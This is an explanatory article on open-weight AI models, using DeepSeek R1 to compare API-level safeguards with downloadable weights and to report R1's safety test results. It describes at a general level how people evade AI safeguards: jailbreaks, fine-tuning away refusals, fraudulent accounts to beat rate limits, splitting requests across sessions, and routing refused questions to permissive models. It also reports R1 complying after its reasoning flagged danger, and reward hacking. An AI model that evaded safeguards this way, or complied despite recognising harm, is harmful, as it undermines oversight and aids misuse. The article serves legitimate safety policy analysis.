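# Open-weight AI models such as DeepSeek R1 and the control of their safety behaviour after release

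## Open weights, API access and the release of DeepSeek R1

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. With most of the best-known chatbots, the company that trained the model keeps it on its own computers, and users send requests over the internet. The company can change the model or stop serving it at any time. A company that publishes a model's weights can still do this on its own service, but it cannot control copies that others have downloaded.

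A model's safety behaviour is its trained tendency to refuse or treat carefully requests that could lead to serious harm, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. This tendency is stored in the weights along with the model's other abilities, so anyone who can change the weights can change it too. People disagree about how much danger this creates and what developers and governments could do about it. DeepSeek R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a useful example because it was strong for its time and the company described its training in some detail.

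### What weights are and how training sets them

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its input is a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a probability for every token that might come next. To write an answer, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. In its public explanation of how its models work, DeepSeek stresses that the model calculates its answers and does not look up stored copies of its training text. The weights are the numbers in the calculation. Engineers decide how many there are and how they combine, and training sets their values. A file of weights contains no readable list of rules.

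Pre-training comes first and takes most of the computing. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and compares its probabilities, at each position, with the token that really comes next. If θ stands for all the weights and x_t for the token at position t, training tries to make this quantity small:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

The sum is larger when the model gave the real next token a low probability. An algorithm called gradient descent works out which way to change each weight slightly to reduce L, makes the changes, and moves on to the next batch of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model underneath R1, was trained this way on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this took just under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text fluently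 but does not yet behave like an assistant.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a good answer, and the same algorithm used in pre-training raises the probability of those answers. Anyone with the weights, some examples and enough computing power can do this as well as the original developer can, for good or bad purposes.

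In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a question instead of learning from a supplied answer. Each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. DeepSeek's version takes 16 attempts at each question and compares each attempt's score, r, with the scores of the whole group, using A = (r − mean) / standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

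DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, rewarding only correct answers and a required layout. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that the resulting model, R1-Zero, raised its score from 15.6% to 77.9% during training on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems for strong high-school mathematicians. The model learned to write long chains of reasoning and check its own work, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English.

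R1 itself therefore went through a longer sequence:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with a small extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning answers, most of them sampled from the model of the previous stage and kept only if correct; the other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar work.
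4. It ran reinforcement learning a second time, now also rewarding answers that separate scoring models rated as helpful or safe.

### Forms of release

An application programming interface (API) lets one program use another. When a provider offers a model through an API, the model stays on the provider's computers and answers requests sent to it. Customers receive its outputs but not its weights. A chat website gives people the same sort of access through a browser.

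Some providers also offer fine-tuning through their API. A customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer sends requests to that copy. This lets customers influence the model's behaviour, but the provider still holds the altered weights and can inspect the examples, test the tuned model or withdraw it.

Users who download a model's weights can run it without the provider, on a computer they choose, with or without an internet connection. They can also fine-tune it without asking permission. A company can also host the model for others, as NVIDIA does under its own terms on its *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1* page.

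Open source in the strict sense also includes the training data and training code, so that outsiders can study how the model was made and try to rebuild it. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models are an example. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for slightly less in its Open Source AI Definition. The definition requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a similar system.

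DeepSeek released R1's weights for download and also offered the model through an API. The company's announcement called R1 "fully open-source", and much of the press followed it. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum, in the thread *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, pointed out that an MIT licence alone does not make a model meet the initiative's definition of open-source AI. "Open-weight" is the more exact term. The difference matters less for safety than the terms suggest, since a person who wants to alter a model's behaviour needs the weights but can usually do without the original training data.

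### What DeepSeek published on 20 January 2025

DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 was available that day through a website and an API, and that it had released the weights and a technical report. The company posted R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. R1 and R1-Zero each have 671 billion parameters but use only 37 billion for any one token, because they have a design known as a mixture of experts. Most layers contain 256 alternative blocks of weights, of which the model uses 8 for each token, plus one block that always runs.

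The six smaller models are distilled, meaning they learned from the outputs of a larger model. DeepSeek took existing open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, and fine-tuned them on the same 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1. DeepSeek's model card, the description that accompanies the files, gives the models' scores. The last two columns below are calculated by multiplication, using the rounded parameter counts in the models' names.

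| Distilled model | Starting model | AIME 2024, first attempt | Weights at 2 bytes each | Weights at half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% | 3 GB | 0.75 GB |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 28 GB | 7 GB |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 64 GB | 16 GB |
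| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% | 140 GB | 35 GB |

GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024 without this kind of reasoning training, scored 9.3% on the same problems. Distillation transferred a good part of R1's mathematical ability to models a tenth of its size or less.

DeepSeek released R1's code and weights under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in common use. Users may run the model privately or commercially, modify it and pass it on. They may also distribute modified versions under different terms and without source code, according to a summary that DeepSeek later added to the licence file (ConductAtlas, 2026). The only condition is that users keep the licence and copyright notice. DeepSeek also allowed users to train other models on R1's outputs, which many AI companies forbid. Licensing is more complicated for the Llama-based models, because their starting models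 came under Meta's own licences.

R1's licence was a change of policy. DeepSeek had released earlier models under its own licence, and the text in ScanCode LicenseDB required every derivative version to carry at least the same use restrictions as the original. Such a clause cannot physically stop misuse, but it gives the developer contractual grounds for complaint against a person who misuses the model. DeepSeek gave up those grounds when it released R1.

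DeepSeek did not publish the training data. Its paper describes the pre-training text only as web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English, and gives counts and categories for the data used in later stages. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the version published in *Nature* in September 2025, directs readers to samples of the data, but these fall far short of the full set. The code that DeepSeek says it releases with its models is for running them, so outsiders who wanted to repeat the training had to write their own training code from the paper's description. The download also did not include the risk control system that DeepSeek uses with the model on its own service.

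### What the training cost

The reported $294,000 cost of R1 excludes its base model. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper breaks the figure down into 101,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for producing fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1, all priced at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. R1's training started from the finished weights of DeepSeek-V3-Base. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published a month before R1, puts the full training of V3 at 2.788 million GPU hours, or $5.576 million at the same rent. The two costs total a little under $5.9 million.

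Even that amount covers only the final runs. The V3 figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments. The R1 table includes only H800 hours, so it omits the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran with a smaller model on other GPUs. Neither figure includes salaries or the cost of buying the machines.

The share of computing used at each stage of training matters more for control than the total. The stages that turned a text predictor into R1, including training with safety rewards, used about 5% of the computing. Anyone who downloads R1 gets the results of the other 95% free and can start modifying the model from there.

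### What it takes to run R1

To run at a useful speed, a model needs its weights in fast memory. DeepSeek published R1 in an 8-bit number format, which uses one byte per parameter, so its 671 billion parameters take up about 671 GB. (Some pages list 685 billion because the files include an extra module that predicts one more token ahead.) The 37 billion active parameters determine how much arithmetic each token requires. Using only some of the parameters at a time does little to reduce the memory needed, since the next token may use different blocks and all of them have to be loaded.

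No single GPU of the time came close to that capacity. An H800 has 80 GB, so the eight that usually share a server hold 640 GB, which is slightly too little. Eight of Nvidia's later H200s, at 141 GB each, hold 1,128 GB, which leaves room for the working memory that grows with each conversation. A copy of DeepSeek's model card on a Dell site lists servers with H200s, or with AMD's comparable MI300X, as suitable for R1. DeepSeek's own installation, which serves a great many people at once, is much bigger. The V3 report describes units of 32 GPUs for processing prompts and 320 for generating answers.

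Most private individuals could not afford to run R1 at full size, but a company, a university or a modestly funded group easily could, and it could rent the hardware instead of buying it. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour, two servers with eight H800s each would cost $32 an hour. Downloading the model takes about an hour and a half on a one-gigabit connection. Users can also shrink R1 to roughly 336 GB by rounding each weight to four bits (half a byte), though this lowers its quality somewhat.

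The distilled models need much less memory than the full R1. At half a byte per parameter, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions take up about 4 GB and run on an ordinary laptop, and the 32-billion version fits on a single high-end gaming graphics card. Only the largest needs a workstation or a personal computer with unusually large memory.

### Why the release drew attention, and where R1 stands now

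Four months before R1, OpenAI had introduced o1, the first widely known model trained to reason at length before answering, and had kept its weights private. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as o1 on two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME 2024 (79.8% against 79.2%) and MATH-500 (97.3% against 96.4%). The two were nearly equal in competitive programming. R1 trailed on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science (71.5% against 75.7%), and by a wide margin on short factual questions (30.1% against 47.0%). DeepSeek used the o1 scores that OpenAI had reported because access to o1 from mainland China was difficult.

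A model of that quality, free to download and apparently cheap to train, surprised people who had assumed Chinese developers were further behind. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes the shock among global investors and Nvidia's resulting record loss. But R1 had not caught up with the best American models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that same January that OpenAI's o1 was already much weaker than its successor, o3.

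By December 2026, R1 is several generations behind current models. DeepSeek has continued to publish weights. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported the company's claim that its V3.2, from December 2025, came close to the top American models. The strongest open-weight models now come from China and trail the best closed models by some months. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, places Alibaba's Qwen among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world and cites a count of 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies in recent years.

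On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that sets conditions for future downloads. Approval to offer a model on its website or through its API will no longer imply approval to publish the model's weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) adds that the company has not named any model it will hold back.

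## What a provider controls through an API and loses when it publishes the weights

The two forms of release that DeepSeek's new policy separates leave the company with very different amounts of control.

A request to a model behind an API passes through several programs. The provider's software first checks which account sent the request and how many requests that account has sent recently. A filter may then scan the prompt. The model computes an answer, a second filter may scan it, and the provider usually stores a record of the exchange. Only computing the answer uses the model's weights. The other steps are service-level safeguards, meaning filters, monitors and account rules that run around a model. A person who downloads the weights gets the model, including any refusals produced by its training, but none of these safeguards.

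### Accounts and bans

Each API customer has an account and a secret key that goes with every request. The provider can ask for a payment card or proof of identity before issuing a key, refuse customers in some countries, and cancel the key later. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The bans were for many kinds of violations, including use from countries the company does not serve.

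A few bans concern much more serious risks. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes five cases of researchers using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. In one case, in May, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways related to how easily it spreads and how well it evades immunity. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. They banned the linked accounts and shared their findings with other AI companies and government authorities. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, since the same experiments can help develop vaccines.

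The developer of an open-weight model has no such accounts to ban. A download site may know who downloaded the files, but that person can pass them on to anyone. Anthropic also describes a user in China, linked to military research institutions, who was using Claude to write software for suppressing air defences and running a second model on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the user from Claude but had no way to reach the second model, and in all likelihood neither did that model's developer.

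### Input and output filters

The usual filter is a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise one sort of content, such as instructions for growing a pathogen. A provider can run it on the prompt before the main model receives it, on the answer before the customer sees it, or on both. Even when a filter does not stop a user, it can limit the help they get. In another of Anthropic's biology cases, a researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The company's filters blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher did all of it with two models from its weakest class, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the researcher received mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

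A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but users can disable it by not running it, and the weights work just as well without it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call this trivial in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and leave filters out of their survey of safeguards for open-weight models. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, agrees that users can easily remove published filters. It says the filters can still prevent accidents, stop unskilled people from misusing the model, and save work for companies that want to build a safe product on it. DeepSeek did not include its own filters in the R1 download.

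### Monitoring and logs

A filter usually judges one exchange at a time. With logs, a provider can look at many exchanges together, which matters when each request seems harmless by itself. Anthropic found a group in Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group split its work across many sessions so that no single one revealed the purpose, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. Investigators still worked out what the group was building. They could also see that a test firing had apparently failed, because the group came back to Claude within hours to find out why.

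A provider can also learn from its logs that most suspicious-looking use is innocent. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

This control depends on the provider keeping the data. Some services promise not to store business customers' data, and the platform behind the chikungunya request used such an arrangement to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic therefore made 30-day storage compulsory for Claude Fable 5, one of its strongest models, although it knew customers would dislike this.

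A developer receives no record of what happens when its model runs on a user's own hardware. In October 2026, CBS News contrasted this with Anthropic's discovery of the biological work, which was possible partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). Many users choose open-weight models for this privacy. The developer can still see public information, such as download counts and the altered versions that people post. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Download counts show how often people fetched the files, but not how many people are running the model or what they are doing with it.

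### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens an account can send in a minute or a day. It slows down anyone who needs to send many requests, such as someone trying thousands of wordings of a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to answer what it was trained to refuse). It also hinders rivals who want to train a model on another model's answers.

Users can get around a rate limit by opening more accounts. According to Anthropic, operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect nearly 3 million exchanges with Claude on their busiest day. That averages at most about 860 exchanges per account, or one every 100 seconds, which a busy legitimate customer might also reach. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the operators switched to another. The effectiveness of rate limits therefore depends on how well the provider checks who is opening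 accounts.

A user who downloads the weights can test as many prompts as their own hardware or a rented server can run. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses that similar closed models share. The providers of those closed models would not see the early attempts.

### Repair of a discovered flaw

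An API provider can repair a model by changing the weights on its own servers or adding a filter, and every customer gets the repair with their next request. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public.

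The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, and many users will switch if it is better, but nobody has to. Companies that have built the old version into their products may be slow to replace it, and a person who wants to exploit a flaw has good reason to keep the old version.

The security company Mindgard recently found a way to jailbreak Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and obtained instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard told Moonshot but had received no answer when CBS News reported the case. A quick response would have let Moonshot protect the customers of its own service, but copies elsewhere would have stayed unchanged until the people holding them acted.

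### Withdrawal of the model

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The same day, the company announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, as Bove (2026) also reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

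Anthropic obeyed the order but disagreed with it. It understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. It argued that the technique it had reviewed was narrow and had turned up only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The suspension may well have been a mistake, but Anthropic was able to switch off a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people and restore it 19 days later. A company that had published the weights could not have complied, because copies would have been on other people's computers.

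Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator released with published weights in 2022, shows what withdrawing a model achieves once its weights are public. The Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* that it had found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in a public dataset that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and similar models. It also identified an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery.

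In August 2024 Runway removed its copy of the model from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. A researcher had asked Runway only days earlier why the model was still available, but the company called the removal a planned retirement of unmaintained research models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

The model remained easy to find. A Hugging Face page titled *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, still online in July 2026, offers an archival copy and links to another with the same hash as Runway's original. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so matching hashes mean the files are almost certainly identical. Another mirror on the same site is titled *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*. The hosting company DeepInfra kept running the model for logged-in customers on its page *Stable-Diffusion-v1-5*.

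Runway acted almost two years after the model came out, but a much faster withdrawal can fail too. Microsoft released VibeVoice, a model that generates speech, on 25 August 2025. According to its *VibeVoice* page (2025), Microsoft removed the code less than two weeks later, after finding that people were using the tool in ways it had not intended. By 4 September a developer had backed up the code and the models, according to notes on PyPI (2025), a site for sharing Python software. The Hugging Face page *vibevoice-models* later listed a surviving copy of the largest model.

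Removing a model from a popular site still has some effect. Bengio and colleagues consider it a significant barrier to casual users, who may not know where else to look, and the UK AI Security Institute expects it to slow the model's spread. Removal is less effective when users know about it in advance. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that when Civitai, another model-sharing site, announced a ban on models made to imitate real people, its users organised to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face.

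### Three differences and their remedies

Casper and colleagues write that open-weight models are harder to manage than closed ones because people can modify them arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. Publishing the weights causes all three problems, but a measure that helps with one may not help with the others.

Protection against modification has to be built into the weights. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, or train the model to be harder to modify. It can also try to undo its own safeguards before release to see what others could achieve. Stable Diffusion 1.5 could produce abusive images without being modified, so making it harder to modify would not have solved that problem. Removing such images from its training data might have helped.

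A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see how people use their own copies. Researchers are working on ways to recognise a model or trace its origins after people have copied and altered it. Some add a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the model. Users can switch off a watermark that depends on the program that picks each token, so other designs place it in the weights. Researchers also use statistical tests to check whether two models were trained separately or one descends from the other. These methods could help investigators after an incident or help a developer enforce a licence, but they do not let the developer see what someone types into a private copy or stop that person.

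Because published weights spread irreversibly, a developer can do little after publication, and the useful decisions come earlier. In a staged release, the developer first offers the model to a small group or through an API, and can still reverse that decision. It watches how people use the model and publishes the weights only if it finds nothing alarming.

Casper and colleagues also discuss technical arrangements that stop short of full publication:

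- **Split deployment** puts part of the model on the user's machine and keeps the rest on the developer's server. The two must communicate for every token, which is slow, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small.
- **Hardware locking** ties a model to particular secure machines, which many users do not have.
- **Homomorphic encryption** is a way of computing on encrypted data. The developer would publish an encrypted model and keep the sole ability to prepare inputs for it. Current methods handle models with tens of millions of parameters, so R1, with 671 billion, is roughly ten thousand times too big.

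All of these methods work by withholding something the user needs to run the model independently. A model released this way is not really open-weight, and its users lose much of what they wanted from an open-weight model.

### Fine-tuning services, outside hosts and stolen weights

Some arrangements fall between an ordinary API and a public download. The table shows who has control in each.

| Arrangement | Who can change the weights | Who can monitor use | Who can end use |
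|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, ordinary API | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| Closed model, fine-tuning API | The provider, using customers' examples | The provider | The provider |
| Open-weight model on a host with filters | Anyone with a copy | The host, for its own customers | The host, on its own service |
| Leaked or stolen weights | Anyone with a copy | Nobody except the person running the copy | Nobody, once copies have spread |

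A provider that offers fine-tuning through an API gives up some control over how its model is modified. Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies showing how fine-tuning undermines safeguards used these APIs, so their results apply to closed models too. Customers can disguise harmful examples in the training data they upload, and nobody yet has a reliable way to detect this. But the provider keeps the altered model, so it can still filter and log the model's answers.

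When a company hosts an open-weight model, its customers may face as many restrictions as they would with a closed one. DeepInfra, for example, requires a login for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway released. But the host sets these restrictions, so Runway cannot use them to enforce its own decisions. They also apply only to the host's customers, who can avoid them by moving to another host or downloading the model.

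A closed model whose weights are leaked or stolen is in much the same position as an open-weight one, and in some ways a worse one. Bengio and colleagues point out that closed models are on average more capable, and that thieves do not face the legal and commercial pressures that make companies careful. The developer may also not know about the theft, and has had no chance to prepare the model for release.

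As of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights. But RAND, an American research institute, counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its answers. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of doing this covertly, and attributes more than 12 million exchanges over 14 days in July 2026 to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in the accusation. It is concerned that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards. If the rival then publishes its own weights, anyone can download some of the abilities that the first company kept behind an API.

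### When API controls fail

A defender of open weights can reply that the controls on closed models do not work very well either. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation into people who asked ChatGPT how to make bioweapons or poisons in the summer of 2025 and received answers. Most of the questions were about poisons.

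Anthropic's own cases include similar failures. A reseller's customer used Anthropic's Opus 5 model to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filters did not block the work, which had a plausible medical purpose. The operator of the platform in the chikungunya case was back within days of the bans. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

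These failures weaken the case for relying on filters alone, but a provider that fails to stop a request can still act afterwards. It may have a record of the exchange, as in the ChatGPT case, where scientists and defence experts could read the answers and judge how accurate and useful they were. It can close the account, look for others connected to it and warn other companies. It can also use what it learns to catch later attempts. Anthropic, for example, updated its filters after studying 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If a flaw is bad enough, the provider can suspend the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do these things only on a service that it runs itself.

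How much this helps depends on which other models the user can turn to. The operator of the chikungunya platform changed its software so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. It also added an automatic test that failed if such a question reached Claude. Anthropic could make its own model harder for these researchers to use, but it had no control over the alternatives.

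## How safe R1 was as released

On DeepSeek's website and API, R1 had two safeguards, the refusals it learned in training and a filter that checked its answers. People who downloaded the weights got only the refusals. DeepSeek later tested the model with and without the filter, so its results show how much each safeguard contributed.

### Safety training inside the weights

DeepSeek trained a separate model, called a safety reward model, to judge whether answers were safe, because safety is harder to check automatically than the answer to a mathematics problem, which a simple program can check. Guo and colleagues describe 106,000 prompts with answers written by models, each answer marked safe or unsafe under the company's guidelines. The safety reward model learned from these examples to give safe answers a higher score.

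In the second stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used this model to score R1's whole response, including the reasoning before the final answer, since either part can contain harmful content. Another reward model, trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, scored the helpfulness of the final answer only. Each general prompt belonged to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, so R1 was never rewarded for both on the same prompt.

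The stage lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the safety and helpfulness rewards only in the last 400. It had found that longer training on such rewards leads to reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce answers that score well without being better. If DeepSeek kept the previous stage's 32 questions per step, as the paper suggests, those 400 steps covered at most 12,800 questions, which included mathematics, code and ordinary requests as well as safety prompts.

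The six distilled models did not go through this stage. DeepSeek left reinforcement learning out of their training because it only wanted to show that distillation worked.

### The risk control system on DeepSeek's service

DeepSeek calls its filter a risk control system. Software compares each user's message with a list of keywords linked to safety and ethics. If it finds a match, it sends the message and R1's answer to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, with instructions for reviewing them. V3 checks the answer against 11 standards and lists any that it breaks. The service uses this review to decide whether to withdraw the exchange. A harmful question that contains none of the keywords never reaches V3.

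The standards forbid help with weapons, drugs, cybercrime and self-harm. They also require answers to follow local law, and they forbid predicting stock market crashes or explaining how to get around network restrictions. Some of these rules have little to do with serious harm.

DeepSeek published the review instructions and advised companies that host R1 to build a similar review system. V3's weights are public too, so a careful company could reproduce much of DeepSeek's system. But V3 is as large as R1, so the company would have to pay for a second set of servers or use a weaker model as the reviewer.

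### DeepSeek's own results

DeepSeek published its safety report with the *Nature* paper in September 2025, eight months after R1's release. For its main test, the company wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 topics and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions across both languages. The topics fall into four groups: discrimination, illegal acts, harm to people, and ethics.

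GPT-4o labelled each answer unsafe if it broke the standards, safe if it dealt with the question and warned of the risks, or a rejection if it was a bare refusal or an irrelevant reply. DeepSeek compared a sample of these labels with human judgements and reports more than 95% agreement. It then repeated the test with the same questions randomly combined with 2,232 jailbreak templates.

| Model | Unsafe, direct question | Rejected, direct question | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Rejected, with jailbreak |
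|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, weights only | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, weights only | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |

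R1 gave unsafe answers to about 25% of the 1,120 direct questions without risk control and about 8.5% with it. The difference was far greater under jailbreaks, where the weights alone gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time and the full service 4.3%. The service gave unsafe answers less often to jailbroken questions than to direct ones, probably because the added text made the filter more likely to react. The service rejected 87.3% of the jailbroken questions.

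Guo and colleagues conclude that R1's inherent safety is at a "moderate level", comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for direct questions, to which R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time and GPT-4o 22.0%. The comparison may even slightly understate R1's relative safety, because the results for other companies' models include any filters those companies run. On DeepSeek's test of 9,330 questions in 50 languages, in which a refusal earned most of the credit, R1's weights scored 74.2% and GPT-4o 75.2%. Under jailbreaks, however, the weights gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o, so the conclusion does not describe what a determined user could get from a downloaded copy.

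The report also praises R1's handling of illegal acts. With the risk-control filter, 6.6% of its answers in that group were unsafe, the lowest share of the four groups. Without the filter, the share was 28.9%, the second highest, so the good result was mostly due to the filter.

### R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3

V3 is the most useful comparison for R1 because the two share a base model, so differences between them come from later training. Researchers can also test both without DeepSeek's filter.

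*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested R1 and V3 on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing AI models. Both models ran through Together, a hosting company, so DeepSeek's risk control system played no part. Llama-Guard, a classifier made by Meta, judged 30.0% of R1's answers harmful and 18.0% of V3's. Requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs accounted for half of the difference. The percentages for that category imply that R1 gave harmful answers to 13 of the 28 requests and V3 to one. The sample is small, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

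*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used several larger sets of prompts. AirBench has 5,694 prompts on topics drawn from government regulations and company policies. Two smaller sets tested whether a model would help with cyberattacks and whether it would run malicious code. GPT-4o judged the answers, and on all three sets it counted an answer as safe only if nothing in it would help with the harmful request.

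The table shows the share of unsafe answers in each test. Zhou and colleagues report safety rates for direct requests, so the table shows 100% minus those rates.

| Test | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 1,120 questions | 25.2% | 17.6% |
| 200 HarmBench requests (*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*) | 30.0% | 18.0% |
| 5,694 AirBench prompts (Zhou and colleagues) | 48.4% | 61.2% |
| 377 cyberattack requests (Zhou and colleagues) | 92.6% | 85.4% |
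| 500 code-execution tasks (Zhou and colleagues) | 50.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek's questions with jailbreaks | 85.9% | 36.4% |
| HarmBench requests with jailbreaks (*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*) | 72.5% | 66.0% |
| 810 other jailbreak prompts (Zhou and colleagues) | 73.9% | 84.6% |

R1 did worse than V3 in six of the eight tests. The evidence is strongest for technical requests about weapons and computer attacks. It is weaker for jailbreaks, because the very large gap that DeepSeek measured did not appear in the outside tests, and in one of them R1 resisted jailbreaks better than V3.

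Later versions of R1 and V3 were about equally safe on direct requests, but the R1 version was clearly more resistant to jailbreaks. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) gives results for 20 harmful prompts in each of six categories. On direct requests, R1-0528, an update from May 2025, had a harmful-answer score of 30.0%, and a V3 version from March 2025 scored 30.8%. With jailbreaks, the scores were 39.6% for R1-0528 and 66.7% for the V3 version.

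R1 reasons before it answers, which may explain some of this unevenness. Zhou and colleagues observed that R1 usually refused if its reasoning concluded that a request was unsafe. It answered if the reasoning didn't mention safety or found the request acceptable. Sometimes the reasoning identified a danger early on, but R1 followed the instructions anyway.

R1's unsafe answers tended to be more useful than V3's. Zhou and colleagues took AirBench questions that both models had answered unsafely and scored the answers with two models trained to rate helpfulness, and R1's answers scored higher. In 200 simulated phishing conversations, R1 and V3 both attempted the deception every time, but a judge model gave R1 an average of 2.89 out of 5 for skill and V3 2.17. These ratings came from other models, so they do not show how well R1's attempts would have worked on people.

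### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents in comparisons with American models

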